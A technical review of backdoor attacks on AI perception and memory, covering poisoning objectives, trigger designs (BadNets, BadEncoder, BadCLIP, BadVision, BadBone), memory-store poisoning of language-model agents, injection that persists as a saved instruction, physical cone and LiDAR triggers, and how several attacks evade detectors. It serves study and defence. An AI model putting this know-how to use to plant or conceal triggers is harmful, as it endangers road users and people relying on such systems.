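# Backdoors in AI perception and memory: how hidden triggers are planted, why they persist and how they are detected

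## What a backdoor is and where perception and memory come in

A backdoor in an AI system is a planted rule that makes the system produce an output or action chosen in advance by an attacker, called the target behaviour, when a trigger is present. The system otherwise performs as its owner expects. The trigger may be a sticker on a road sign, an object in view, a phrase in an instruction or a sequence of events. Backdoors are sometimes called trojans. Research on backdoors in deep learning began in 2017 with image classifiers and has since spread to robots, self-driving vehicles and software agents built on language models. In these systems, an attacker can hide a backdoor in perception, which turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings, or in memory, which carries information from earlier moments or trips into the present decision.

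### One camera frame, from lens to brakes

When a self-driving car approaches a stop sign, its camera captures a frame, a grid of pixel values. The perception module searches the frame for regions that might hold an object, labels each region and passes on a short description, such as "stop sign, right-hand side, forty metres". A prediction stage estimates what other road users will do, a planner picks a path and a speed that bring the car to rest at the line, and a controller turns the plan into brake pressure. A survey, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), describes this chain of separate subsystems as the traditional design; newer "end-to-end" systems couple the stages and train them around the final driving behaviour. In both designs, the later stages depend on the output of the earlier ones. If the perception module labels the stop sign as a speed limit sign, the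 car can cross the junction without stopping even though the planner is working correctly. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) traces the same path for robots in general, from a misclassified object through flawed reasoning and an unsafe plan to a dangerous action.

Memory enters this chain at more than one point. The network itself may keep recurrent state, numbers that it computes at one time step and feeds into the next. The driving network in *Not All History Helps* (2026) blends its previous planning state into the current one, weighted by an estimate of how reliable the old state still is, because a plan made at cruising speed can mislead once the car is braking or pulling away. *MomADv2* (2026) reports that, on a public collection of recorded drives, planned trajectories had an average collision rate of 0.76% with its full memory, compared with 0.92% without any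 history.

Commercial cars also use memory, in a simpler form. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four popular vehicle models and found that commercial systems commonly store a detected sign's type and location until the car has passed it. This makes it harder to hide a real sign and easier to make a false one appear. Suppose a trick fools the detector with probability p at each of n detection moments, and assume for simplicity that the moments are independent. Hiding a real sign requires fooling the detector every time, which has probability pⁿ, while making a false sign appear requires fooling it at least once, which has probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.9 and n = 10, these probabilities are 35% and practically 100%.

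Some research systems add a memory store, a database outside the network. *DiLu* (2023) is an early driving example. It describes the scene in text and converts the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar scenes. It then retrieves past cases with similar embeddings and gives them to a language model as worked examples. The model decides what to do, and the system saves sound reasoning to the store for later use. *When Does Experience Memory Help Closed-Loop LLM Driving Agents* (2026) treats retrieving past situations and the actions that worked in them as an established pattern among language-model drivers. According to *XMind* (2026), some stores keep objects and events only within one drive, while its own store carries the outcomes of risky decisions from one drive to the next. A false entry in a store that persists between drives could influence a trip long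 after someone wrote it.

### The definition and the training objective

Write f for the model, x for an ordinary input, y for the right answer, t for the trigger, x ⊕ t for the input with the trigger added, and z for the attacker's target. A backdoored model satisfies, for nearly all x,

f(x) = y and f(x ⊕ t) = z.

In a classifier z is a label. In an object detector it may be a missing pedestrian, and in a driving agent an action.

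An attacker gets such a model by choosing its parameters θ to minimise a sum of two losses, where a loss ℓ is a number that grows as the model's answer departs from the desired one:

average of ℓ(f(x), y) over clean examples + λ × average of ℓ(f(x ⊕ t), z) over triggered examples.

The clean term preserves ordinary performance, the triggered term installs the rule, and λ sets the balance between them. *Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) gives this general form, along with an optional third term for how easily a person or a program could spot the tampered examples. It also notes that if an attacker has poisoned m of the N training examples, setting λ = m/(N − m) gives every example equal weight. The attacker's objective is then the ordinary training loss on the tampered dataset, so a victim who trains on that dataset in good faith carries out the attack.

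Researchers report three numbers. The poisoning rate is m/N, the share of training examples that the attacker altered or added; for a memory store, it is the share of entries. Clean accuracy is performance on inputs without the trigger. Attack success rate is the share of triggered cases in which the target behaviour occurs. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) expresses the last two as probabilities over held-out test data, Pr[f(x) = y] and Pr[f(x ⊕ t) = z]. The second formula includes test images that already belong to the target class z. With ten equally common classes, a model without a backdoor would therefore score about 10%, so a low but non-zero rate does not necessarily mean that a backdoor exists.

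### The BadNets experiment

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) reported the experiment that started the field. In its scenario, a user sends a network design to an outside trainer and accepts the trained weights if their accuracy on a private validation set reaches an agreed level. The trainer cannot change the architecture, so the backdoor has to be in the weights.

Their training data were 8,612 images of US traffic signs in three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. They pasted a small picture (a yellow square, a bomb or a flower) onto some of the signs, scaled to look about the size of a Post-it note. They relabelled the altered stop signs as speed limit signs, then trained one detector for each picture.

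| | Honest network | Yellow square | Bomb | Flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, all signs | 90.0% | 89.3% | 87.1% | 90.2% |
| Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs | 88.3% | 82.9% | 76.3% | 84.7% |
| Triggered stop signs labelled as speed limits | – | 90.3% | 94.2% | 93.7% |

All three backdoored networks have average accuracy close enough to the clean network's to pass inspection. The bomb network did lose 12 points on the speed-limit class, which might have made a user suspicious if they had compared it class by class with a clean copy. But a user who has outsourced the training usually has no clean copy.

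A second version of the attack made the network give signs with the trigger a random wrong label. A clean network, used as a control, still classified 82.0% of signs bearing the yellow square correctly, while the backdoored network classified only 1.3% correctly. So the sticker does little harm by itself, and the damage comes from the training. Gu and his co-authors also found groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer (the last one that extracts visual features) that became active only when the trigger was in the image.

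They then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled the sign a speed limit with 95% confidence. This test of one sign, without a moving car, shows that a trigger added digitally in training can work as a physical object, but not how often it would. Finally, they retrained the last layers of the network on clean Swedish signs, as a user adapting a downloaded model might, which weakened the backdoor but didn't remove it. The retrained network's accuracy was 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on triggered ones, compared with 72.7% and 70.2% for a network adapted from a network without a backdoor. Amplifying the trigger neurons twentyfold before release lowered accuracy on triggered signs to 45.1%, but also lowered accuracy on clean signs to 68.3%.

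Gu and colleagues gave no poisoning rate for the signs, but in a companion experiment on handwritten digits, 10% was enough. Later work often uses far smaller rates. At 1%, a set of 50,000 images contains 500 poisoned images and 49,500 clean ones, which makes λ about 0.01. If the set has ten classes of 5,000 images each, and the attacker draws the 500 from nine classes and relabels them as the tenth, the target class grows to 5,500 images, one in eleven of which carries the trigger. Over 20 passes through the data, the network is shown the trigger 10,000 times, always with the same label. Nothing else in those images predicts that label as well, so learning the rule is an easy way to reduce the loss. A reviewer who opens 100 images at random has a 37% chance of seeing no poisoned ones.

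### Why clean accuracy cannot reveal it

In the BadNets scenario, the user's validation set holds only clean images, so clean accuracy measures only how the network behaves on those images. Suppose two networks give identical answers on every clean image, but one has a backdoor that makes it return z whenever t appears. Their clean accuracies are equal, while their attack success rates are at opposite ends of the scale. Even 100% clean accuracy therefore puts no limit on behaviour under the trigger. One triggered image among 10,000 test images would hardly help, because it would change accuracy by at most 0.01 of a percentage point, which any reader would take for noise.

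Li and colleagues contrast backdoors with classical data poisoning, which degrades a model across the board, so a user can catch it by measuring performance on a local test set. A backdoor attacker tries to preserve ordinary accuracy, which the clean term of the objective rewards. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) derives a bound on error over clean data, and k poisoned examples among n raise that bound only by a factor of 1/(1 − k/n), or 1.01 for 500 in 50,000. In the handwritten-digit experiment, one backdoored network's average clean error was slightly lower than the honest network's, 0.48% against 0.50%. Good accuracy on clean data therefore does not rule out a backdoor, which limits what acceptance tests can establish before a vehicle or an agent goes into service.

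### Four ways in

The routes differ in how much the attacker must control. Li and colleagues analyse the three that change the model's weights. Matsuoka's *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds those that leave the weights unchanged, including the memory store.

| Way in | What the attacker needs to control | What the user can still do | Where the rule sits |
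|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Some examples, often with their labels | Clean the data, run the training, inspect the model | Weights |
| Outsourced training | The data and the training procedure | Fix the architecture, test or retrain the result | Weights |
| Published weights | Everything up to the released file | Retrain the model if the file is open, filter its inputs | Weights |
| Memory store | One or more stored entries | Replace the model, audit or rebuild the store | Database |

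Attackers can sometimes gain access to training data cheaply. According to the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST, the US standards institute (2025), publishers often distribute large datasets as lists of web addresses. It adds that an attacker may be able to buy some of the domains and change what later users download. Attackers who cannot change the labels, for example because an outside service assigns them, can still mount "clean-label" attacks, though these typically need more poisoned examples.

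Gu and colleagues examined published weights in the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular repository of pre-trained models. They found 22 entries with no checksum, the short code that lets a user confirm that a file is the one its publisher released. The file for one well-liked model did not match its checksum. Gu and colleagues suspected a forgotten update, but none of the 24 comments on the model mentioned the mismatch. Pretrained encoders, networks that turn inputs into embeddings for reuse in many systems, increase the risk from published weights because one tampered file can reach every product built on it.

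An attacker does not need access to training or weights to write to a memory store, and AgentPoison, an attack on agents' stored memories, works without either. Let M be the store and r(x, M) the entries that the system retrieves for input x, so that the system acts on f(x, r(x, M)). The attacker leaves f unchanged and adds an entry e that the system retrieves for inputs containing the trigger but not for ordinary ones. When e is not retrieved, the system behaves exactly as it did before the attack, whereas a system with a backdoor in its weights does so only approximately. Memory poisoning, the writing of false or malicious entries into a store, is a form of backdoor because the entry stays dormant until the trigger appears, unlike a false entry that is retrieved for every query, which is just bad data.

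How long the rule lasts also depends on its location. A backdoor in the weights is present in every copy of the model and remains after all memory is cleared. One in a memory store lasts as long as the store keeps the entry, and it can spread to every agent that shares the store. Matsuoka concludes that replacing the model does not remove a backdoor from memory, and that scanning the weights will not detect it.

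### Two attacks that look similar

An adversarial example is an input altered to fool a model that nobody has tampered with. The attacker searches for the alteration by querying the model many times or by using its gradients, which show how each small change to the input shifts the output. The search exploits differences between how the model and a person process the same image. A backdoor attacker can pick the pattern first and train the model to respond to it, so even a plain yellow square will work. Adversarial stickers can also be unreliable outside the laboratory. When Wang and colleagues tried published sticker attacks on their four cars, 28 of 30 combinations had no effect, an overall success rate of 6.7% compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. We can infer little about backdoors from these figures, because nobody had planted one in the cars.

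Backdoors are harder to distinguish from universal adversarial perturbations, which are single patterns that fool a clean model on many different inputs. Such a pattern acts like a trigger and differs only in how it came about. A trigger-like weakness that a model learns from ordinary data, without an attacker's involvement, is called a natural backdoor.

Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. NIST explains that text in a web page or an email can therefore act as a command, even though the user never wrote it. In a one-session injection, the malicious rule arrives with the input and normally disappears when the session ends. Matsuoka's test for telling a backdoor from such an injection is to clear the current context and check whether the rule survives. An injection can become a backdoor if the injected text causes the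 agent to save a conditional instruction to its memory. A later, harmless-looking query, perhaps from a different person, can then activate that instruction. Restarting the agent ends a one-session injection, but once the instruction has been saved, someone has to rebuild the memory store from records of known origin.

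## Laboratory experiments on image models

Researchers have studied backdoors most closely in image classifiers, usually through experiments on public datasets, as in BadNets, the first such study. Later attacks use triggers that are harder to notice. Some also plant the backdoor in a pretrained encoder instead of a single classifier, so it can pass to many systems built on that encoder.

### From patches to triggers made for one image

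The trigger designs in this part date from 2017 to 2021. They are no longer current, but researchers still borrow from them and compare newer attacks against them.

The BadNets stickers were small patches, identical on every poisoned image. A network learns such a patch easily because it is a strong local pattern that ordinary images lack, but people can also spot it easily. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) introduced a fainter trigger, a pattern blended into the whole image, so the network has to learn a weak signal spread over all the pixels. With random noise as the pattern, 115 poisoned face images were enough for an attack success rate above 97%, while accuracy on ordinary images stayed close to a clean model's 97.83%.

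The trigger in *WaNet* (2021) is a slight warping of the image, which networks are good at detecting but people are not. The first networks trained this way had high attack success and high accuracy on clean images, but they had learned to detect small pixel artefacts left by the warping instead of the warping itself. A high success rate therefore does not prove that a network has learned the intended trigger.

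*BadScan* (Deshmukh, Nagaonkar and colleagues, 2024) tested the patch, the warp and a faint reflection, like one in a window pane, on several kinds of network. The experiments used CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 60,000 thumbnail photographs in ten classes, with a poisoning rate of 33%. Each table cell gives accuracy on clean images, then on triggered images.

| Trigger | ResNet-50 (convolutional) | ViT-S (transformer) | VMamba (reads patches in sequence) |
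|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 84.0% → 15.1% | 94.4% → 50.3% | 93.4% → 66.5% |
| Warp | 84.6% → 17.5% | 94.4% → 74.0% | 93.5% → 87.0% |
| Reflection | 83.7% → 8.4% | 96.5% → 38.2% | 94.9% → 50.7% |

The loss of accuracy varied widely between networks. The warp lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 67 points and VMamba's by only 6.5. These figures count every wrong label, whether or not it is the one the attacker wanted, so they are not attack success rates.

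In all of these attacks the poisoned images carry wrong labels, and a reviewer who sees a cat labelled "truck" may become suspicious. A clean-label attacker alters only images that already belong to the target class. Adding the trigger to trucks labelled "truck" teaches the network little, because it can already learn the label from the truck itself. Turner, Tsipras and Madry (2019), whose work Abbasi and colleagues summarise, therefore used adversarial changes or a generative model to make the target images harder to recognise, so that the trigger became the more dependable clue. Because the attacker can poison only the target class, the poisoning rate cannot exceed that class's share of the data, which is 10% in CIFAR-10 and roughly 0.1% in ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes and about 1.3 million training images.

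Nguyen and Tran (2020) trained a second network, a generator, to compute a different trigger for each picture instead of using one common pattern. The victim network learns a relation between a picture and its trigger, and a trigger copied from one picture is not meant to work on another. This hinders trigger inversion, which looks for one small change that works on many inputs. According to Abbasi and colleagues, reconstruction tools that work well on reusable patches work poorly on triggers of this kind.

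### BadEncoder and the systems built on it

An attacker who targets a pretrained encoder has no labels to change, because the encoder's users train their own small classifiers on top of it. *BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) plants a backdoor in the embeddings instead, and later attacks reuse its objective.

The attacker starts from a clean encoder E and fine-tunes it into a backdoored one, E′. This takes a collection of unlabelled images x, a trigger t and at least one reference image r from the target class, such as a photograph of a truck from the web. Write s for the cosine similarity of two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The attacker minimises

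− average s(E′(x ⊕ t), E′(r)) − λ₁ s(E′(r), E(r)) − λ₂ average s(E′(x), E(x)).

The first term moves the embedding of every triggered image towards that of the truck. The second keeps the truck's embedding where the clean encoder had put it, and the third does the same for ordinary images.

If a company downloads E′ and trains a classifier h on its own clean data, the finished system computes h(E′(x)). E′ gives ordinary images almost the same embeddings as the clean encoder does, so h learns nearly what it would have learned from that encoder, including to label embeddings near r as "truck". E′ maps a triggered image close to r, so h labels it a truck. The company's data contain no triggers, so training h does not counter the backdoor. The backdoor works on any classifier that labels r correctly. If the system has no truck class, triggered images still land near r, but the attacker cannot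 be sure which label they will get.

In the main experiment, Jia and colleagues trained an encoder on CIFAR-10 without labels, backdoored it and built classifiers for other datasets. They made a separate backdoored encoder for each row below. The trigger was a white square in the corner of the image.

| Task built on the encoder | Clean accuracy, clean → backdoored encoder | Triggered images given the target label, clean → backdoored encoder |
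|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 81.84% → 82.27% | 2.79% → 98.64% |
| House numbers | 58.50% → 69.32% | 37.53% → 99.14% |
| Everyday objects | 76.14% → 76.18% | 10.38% → 99.73% |

The clean encoder's 37.53% on house numbers comes from an unbalanced dataset in which the target digit is the most common. Clean accuracy rose by 11 points on the same task, and Jia and colleagues suspect that the extra fine-tuning improved the features. One encoder could also carry backdoors for all three tasks at once, each triggered by its own coloured square, and the attacks then succeeded between 93% and 100% of the time.

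The attack needs all three terms of its objective. Removing the first cut its success rate on everyday objects to 9.48%, and removing the second cut it to 59.15%. Removing the third damaged the encoder, which reduced clean accuracy to 50.08%, and the success rate fell to 9.09% because the classifier no longer recognised the reference truck. Success also depended on the photograph of the truck. Of three taken from the web, one gave 99.73% success, while the other two gave 11.64% and 0.23% because the finished classifier mislabelled them. Using all three restored success to 99.24%, so an attacker who cannot see the victim's classifier can use several photographs in case it mislabels some.

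Jia and colleagues then backdoored two published encoders, one from Google and the image half of CLIP. CLIP is OpenAI's pair of encoders, trained on 400 million captioned pictures so that a picture and a sentence describing it get similar embeddings. The attack success rate was at least 98.9% on every task. The researchers had no access to CLIP's training data, so they used CIFAR-10 images instead. Neural Cleanse, a trigger-inversion detector, found no backdoor in any of the three CIFAR-10-based classifiers tested.

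According to *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026), developers typically leave CLIP frozen when they build on it, and people defending such a system often have neither its parameters nor a clean validation set.

### Attacks on vision-language encoders

CLIP can label a picture without further training by comparing it with sentences such as "a photo of a banana". An attacker who poisons its training pairs of pictures and captions can therefore link a trigger to a sentence. By 2023, defences such as fine-tuning on clean pairs could counter early attacks of this kind. *BadCLIP* (Liang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) responded by optimising the trigger to be a pattern that the unpoisoned CLIP already represents as similar to both captions about bananas and photographs of bananas. Planting the backdoor then takes only small changes to the weights,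 and training on clean banana pictures does little to undo it. After fine-tuning defences, its success rate was 45.3 percentage points higher than that of earlier attacks. Its successor, *BadCLIP++* (Liang, Jing and colleagues, 2026), achieved 99.99% success with digital triggers by poisoning only 0.3% of the training data. Its success rate stayed above 99.90% under 19 defences, while reducing clean accuracy by less than 0.8%.

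An unrelated attack, also called *BadCLIP* (Bai, Gao and colleagues, 2024), plants the backdoor while someone adapts CLIP by learning better text prompts instead of fine-tuning the whole model. The paper reports attack success rates above 99% in most cases across 11 datasets.

Language models that describe pictures and answer questions about them also use image encoders. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*, Liu and Zhang (2025) introduce BadVision, an attack on these systems. The trigger is a faint noise pattern that changes no pixel by more than 8 of 255 brightness levels. As in BadEncoder, training moves the encoder's representations of triggered images towards that of a target picture and keeps its representations of clean images close to the originals. An added training term teaches the encoder to ignore other noise patterns. The attack does not change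 the language model itself. When shown a triggered photograph of a bus at a stop, the model LLaVA described a painting of a smiling woman, possibly the Mona Lisa.

LLaVA's captions matched the target in 100% of triggered cases on five datasets, and MiniGPT-4's matched it in 98 to 99%. On eight benchmarks, the trigger caused an average relative error of 77.6%, while LLaVA's scores on clean pictures fell by 1.4 points. LLaVA still answered about 35% of questions correctly on two of the benchmarks with the trigger present, but many of those were yes-or-no questions, on which it did little better than guessing. It got 14.73% of open questions right. The backdoor also passed from a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA to the 13-billion version without further training. DECREE, a backdoor detector for encoders, flags any encoder that scores below 0.1. It caught BadEncoder but missed the two BadVision encoders,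 which scored 0.220 and 0.498.

### BadBone, a backdoor that waits for adaptation

In BadEncoder, the model already produces the wrong embedding for triggered images when the victim downloads it. *BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor meant to act only when an image carries both the trigger and a learned prompt, a border of pixels that steers the model. The attack targets visual prompt learning, which adapts a frozen image model to a new task with little computation. The user leaves the weights unchanged and learns a prompt that goes around every input. The model's old outputs are matched to the new labels, so that output number 1 might come to mean "automobile".

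The attacker must alter the model before the victim's prompt exists, so Yang and colleagues simulate that prompt by learning one on data like the victim's. They hold it fixed while they train the model's weights on triggered images with the target label, clean images from the expected task and a sample from the original training set. Then they update the prompt to suit the altered model and repeat the process; two rounds were enough.

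On CIFAR-10, a white square covering 0.2% of the image produced the target label in 98.66% of cases on an adapted ResNet-50 and in 98.92% on a second model, BiT-M. Before adaptation, the backdoored model put 0.10% of triggered ImageNet photographs in the target class, the same share as a clean model. That class is one of 1,000, and 0.10% of the photographs belong there anyway. This shows that the trigger does not produce the target label on the model's original task, but not that adaptation alone raises the rate from 0.10% to 99% on the same images. The clean and backdoored ResNet-50 both misclassify 24.16% of triggered ImageNet photographs, yet the backdoored one misclassifies 27.97% without the trigger, which is hard to reconcile with the other results.

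A careful user could have noticed that the backdoored ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy was 72.03%, against 76.15% for the public original. But because the attacker had already trained it on images similar to the victim's, its accuracy on the victim's task was 91.04%, against 51.58% for a clean model, which would probably please most users.

Yang and colleagues ran three published detectors on six backdoored CIFAR-10 models:

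- Neural Cleanse flags a model when its anomaly score exceeds 2. The six scores lay between 1.03 and 1.45.
- ABS stimulates neurons one by one to find any that take over the output. It rated all six models clean.
- MNTD trains classifiers to tell backdoored models from clean ones. At least 98% of its 50 classifiers flagged each of the two BiT-M models, but no more than 40% flagged any of the four ResNets.

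These detectors scanned the adapted models, with the prompt already in place and only the trigger missing, as in a scan for any ordinary backdoor. Dormancy before adaptation therefore cannot explain the misses, although the paper attributes them to dormancy and Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* likewise describes the clean scans as covering the period before activation.

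Two of three repair methods left the backdoor working. The third, CLP, removed it but reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy on the victim's task from 77.52% to 52.10%, which Yang and colleagues count as a failure. However, a clean ResNet-18 adapted in the same way reaches only 54.10%, so most of the lost accuracy was a gain that came with the backdoor.

The attacker must also guess the victim's task well. When Yang and colleagues prepared the model with photographs of faces and then adapted it to CIFAR-10, the trigger still worked 79.26% of the time, but clean accuracy was 11.50%, barely better than chance. The victim must also match old outputs to new labels as the attacker recommends.

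### Backdoors in the architecture and in the hidden state

All of these rules are stored in numbers that training can change. An architectural backdoor is instead part of the network's design, the code that determines how its layers process an image. In an early example that Deshmukh and colleagues describe, an extra function in the classifier AlexNet greatly amplified an internal signal whenever a visible patch appeared. Their 2024 attack, BadScan, targets VMamba, which cuts an image into patches and reads them in four directions. The altered design checks two small regions for a hidden pattern in the pixel values. If the pattern is present, the design switches to a randomised reading order, and the network can no longer recognise what the picture shows.

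A backdoor built into a model's architecture survives retraining from scratch, because retraining replaces only the weights. With the trigger present, accuracy fell from 93% to 6% on ImageNet and from 94% to 15% on CIFAR-10. The attacker can make the model misclassify an image but cannot control which wrong label it gives. The attack threatens users who download a model's code along with its weights, but not those who supply the architecture themselves, as in the BadNets scenario. Because the backdoor is written in the code, a reviewer could find it there.

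Models of this family also carry a hidden state, a running summary of the patches read so far. It is recurrent state within one picture, and nothing passes to the next frame. In simplified form the state after patch i is

hᵢ = a·hᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ,

where a is the fraction of the old state that survives each step. If a is 0.9, a sticker seen 50 steps before the end retains 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%, of its original influence. A faint signal of strength δ in every patch builds up to about 10δ. This could explain why VMamba resisted the patch better than the other networks in the CIFAR-10 table.

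*BadViM* (Wu and Zhang, 2025) uses the second kind of signal against Vision Mamba, a close relative of VMamba. The trigger is a ripple over the whole image, at the frequencies to which the model is most sensitive. Training also pulls the final hidden state of each triggered image towards the target class's average, much as BadEncoder pulls embeddings. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 was 99.79%, and clean accuracy was 88.01%, compared with 87.95% for a clean model. The success rate stayed above 98% when Wu and Zhang dropped patches, shuffled them or compressed the images as JPEGs, but they didn't test any method that inspects the model.

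Wu and Zhang's experiments show that the attack works on Vision Mamba, but not that Vision Mamba is more exposed than other networks. The same attack reached 99.98% on ResNet-18 and 98.03% on MambaOut, a variant with the state-space part removed. These results give little support to their argument that the hidden state is a central weak point because whoever controls it controls everything the model has seen.

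### How far the laboratory results carry

The great advantage of these experiments is that researchers control the conditions. Jia and colleagues could compare one encoder with and without its backdoor, drop a single term from the objective, and measure the difference on thousands of images. They also published their code, as did Yang and colleagues, so others can repeat the work.

That control comes partly from pasting the trigger in digitally, so every test image carries it at full strength, without glare, blur or an awkward angle. Liang and colleagues report that BadCLIP++ succeeded in 99.99% of attacks on digital images but 65.03% of physical attacks. Small images also help the attacker because the trigger covers a larger share of them. BadEncoder's 10 × 10 square covers almost a tenth of a 32 × 32 image. For the full-sized images of the Google and CLIP encoders, Jia and colleagues enlarged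 it to 50 × 50, about 5% of the picture. Some of the attacked models were also poor classifiers. CLIP without further training recognised only 29.83% of clean traffic signs, so the attack's 99.82% success there is weak evidence of how it would perform against a system accurate enough to use in a car.

Researchers who propose an attack usually also choose the defences it faces and run the rival attacks themselves, which makes comparisons less reliable. In its own paper, BadEncoder succeeded at least 99.3% of the time on CLIP. When Liu and Zhang adapted it to LLaVA's version of CLIP, its success rate averaged 2.2%. The tests differ, since a caption draws on far more of the encoder's output than a class label does. The rerun also badly damaged the encoder, whose embeddings of clean pictures had a similarity of only about 0.55 to the originals, so poor tuning may partly explain the low success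 rate.

Deshmukh and colleagues compare BadScan with the patch attack on ImageNet, but VMamba's clean accuracy was 93% in one test and 66% in the other, which suggests that the conditions differed. Wu and Zhang list BadScan's attack success as 8% and 6%. Those numbers match the accuracy that models attacked with BadScan retained when the trigger was present, where a low figure means that the attack worked. If Wu and Zhang copied them from there, they have listed one of the more destructive attacks on these models as one of the weakest.

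## Experiments with physical triggers on vehicles and robots

A physical trigger is a real object or surface that a system must detect through its own sensors, such as a worn accessory, a traffic cone or a cup on a table. Its appearance changes with distance, angle and light, and any perception error it causes must carry through planning and control to affect how the machine moves. Some researchers add the trigger to recorded data, some use a simulated robot, and a few use real objects and machines.

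### Early tests with faces and traffic cones

Wenger and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, tested worn objects as triggers for face recognition. They took 3,205 pictures of ten volunteers with seven kinds of object. The attacks could be highly successful, but mainly when the object was in the area the network used to detect facial features. Earrings worked poorly as triggers because they hang beside the face.

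Han and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*, used traffic cones as the trigger. One version of their attack falsifies the lane labels in the poisoned images, and another leaves them correct. They reported tests on public datasets and on physical autonomous vehicles. Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, object that the scenes in that work were static. When they reran the attack on recorded images, using a detector called LaneATT, its average success rate was 64% on city streets and 89% on highways.

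### Cones and mud in the lane

A lane detector describes each lane line as a series of points in the image. DBALD, an attack proposed by Liao and colleagues, trains the detector to report no lanes, rotate the lines or shift them all sideways. For the shift, the attacker moves every labelled point in a poisoned image by 60 pixels, from (u, v) to (u + 60, v). A car that steers for the middle of the reported lane would then drift to one side.

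The attacker uses a detector of the same design as the victim's to find the part of the road surface where changing pixels most affects the detector's errors. An image generator then adds a cone or a patch of mud there, constrained to leave the lane markings and nearby vehicles intact. The attacker must therefore have the training images and know which detector the victim will use. At a poisoning rate of 10%, LaneATT's accuracy on clean city images fell only from 75.0% to 74.2%. The table gives results for the sideways shift on LaneATT, with a cone as the trigger.

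| Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Recorded images, normal light | 74.2% |
| Recorded images, shadow | 70.0% |
| Recorded images, night | 70.1% |
| Photographs of real cones on closed roads | 57% |
| The same photographs with simulated rain, blur or occlusion | 45–49% |

The attack succeeds when a lane point lands within 20 pixels of the attacker's chosen position. The detector finds true lane points only about 74% of the time, so the result on recorded images is close to the best any attack could achieve with it. With real cones, the success rate was 17 percentage points lower. Liao and colleagues expected a drop because they had not trained the detector on pictures from those roads. They took only 100 photographs, so the margin of error is about ten points either way.

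They also varied the trigger's size on recorded images. Mud patches 40 pixels wide succeeded 74% of the time, and patches 10 pixels wide succeeded 32% of the time. An object that is 40 pixels wide at 10 metres is 10 pixels wide at 40 metres, so a cone might have little effect until the car is close. This is inferred from image sizes, as they did not measure success at different distances on a road.

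A success rate per photograph also differs from a success rate per drive. If the detector's errors were independent between frames, the reported lane would jump back and forth, and a planner that averages over several frames might ignore many of the jumps. If the errors depend mainly on the cone and the road, the false lane would persist throughout the approach in some places and never appear in others. Still photographs cannot distinguish these cases, and no car in this experiment used the detector's output to steer.

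### A reflective sign in a LiDAR scan

A LiDAR sensor fires laser pulses and records the returning light as a cloud of points, each with a position and a brightness. A detector then draws a three-dimensional box around each object. A physical trigger must therefore produce the right pattern of points, which depends on the trigger's material as well as its shape.

Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues (2025), in *MOBA*, coated a metal plate of about 20 by 30 centimetres with the white pigment titanium dioxide and disguised it as a "Baby on Board" sign in a car's rear window. They chose a rough, matt coating because it scatters light in many directions, whereas polished metal returns a strong signal only when the laser hits it almost head-on. To train the detectors, they added a simulated version of the sign to 15% of the scans in KITTI, a public collection of recorded drives, and changed the labels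 so that the box around the car was too small or missing.

Chaturvedi and colleagues simulate fewer points on the plate as the car gets farther away. If the plate has width w and height h, and the car is at distance d, they place about sw/d points across it and sh/d points down it, where s depends on the sensor's resolution. The total is about s²wh/d², so a plate that returns 100 points at 10 metres returns 25 at 20 metres. They set a minimum number of points so that the most distant plates do not vanish. They calculate brightness by averaging a standard formula for rough surfaces over all viewing angles, because the training data do not include the angle at which each pulse struck.

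The experiments then used about 500 samples of a real car, recorded with a LiDAR sensor and camera. When the goal was to shrink the car's bounding box, the attack succeeded in 90% to 94% of cases on three LiDAR detectors, compared with 34% to 50% for two earlier attacks adapted to use the same kind of sign. It succeeded in 96% of cases on a fourth detector, which combines LiDAR with a camera. When the goal was to make the car disappear, the attack succeeded in 58% of cases on the fourth detector and 95% on one of the LiDAR-only detectors.

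The success rate was 92% from the left, 89% from straight behind and 96% from the right. By distance, it was 100% close up, 80% at medium range and 100% far away. Without the adjustment for distance, the rates at those three distances fell to 69%, 30% and 69%.

These percentages probably rest on far fewer than 500 cases. The results for the three angles match 11 out of 12, 8 out of 9 and 27 out of 28. These add up to 46 out of 49, or 93.9%, which is the overall result for one of the detectors. If there were 49 cases, sampling error alone would leave the true rate anywhere between about 83% and 98%. The advantage of the careful brightness model also looks small, because its 95.9% would be only two cases better than the 91.8% for random brightness values.

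The coating mattered more. The attack succeeded 78% of the time with copper signs, 37% with aluminium ones and between 46% and 51% with paper imitations. Chaturvedi and colleagues give no success rate for their attack on purely digital test scans, so it is unknown how much the rate falls when real signs replace simulated ones. They also tested only the detector's bounding boxes, not the car's planner, which would determine whether a following car brakes too late for a vehicle that appears too small.

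### LiDAR triggers with correct labels

*MIRAGE* (Parsons and Li, 2026) applies the clean-label approach to LiDAR. The attack adds a ball of extra points to cars in 16 of 3,260 training scans, a poisoning rate of 0.5%, and leaves those cars labelled as cars. The detector learns to associate the ball with cars. When the same ball appears on a pedestrian or a cyclist, the detector may report a car there.

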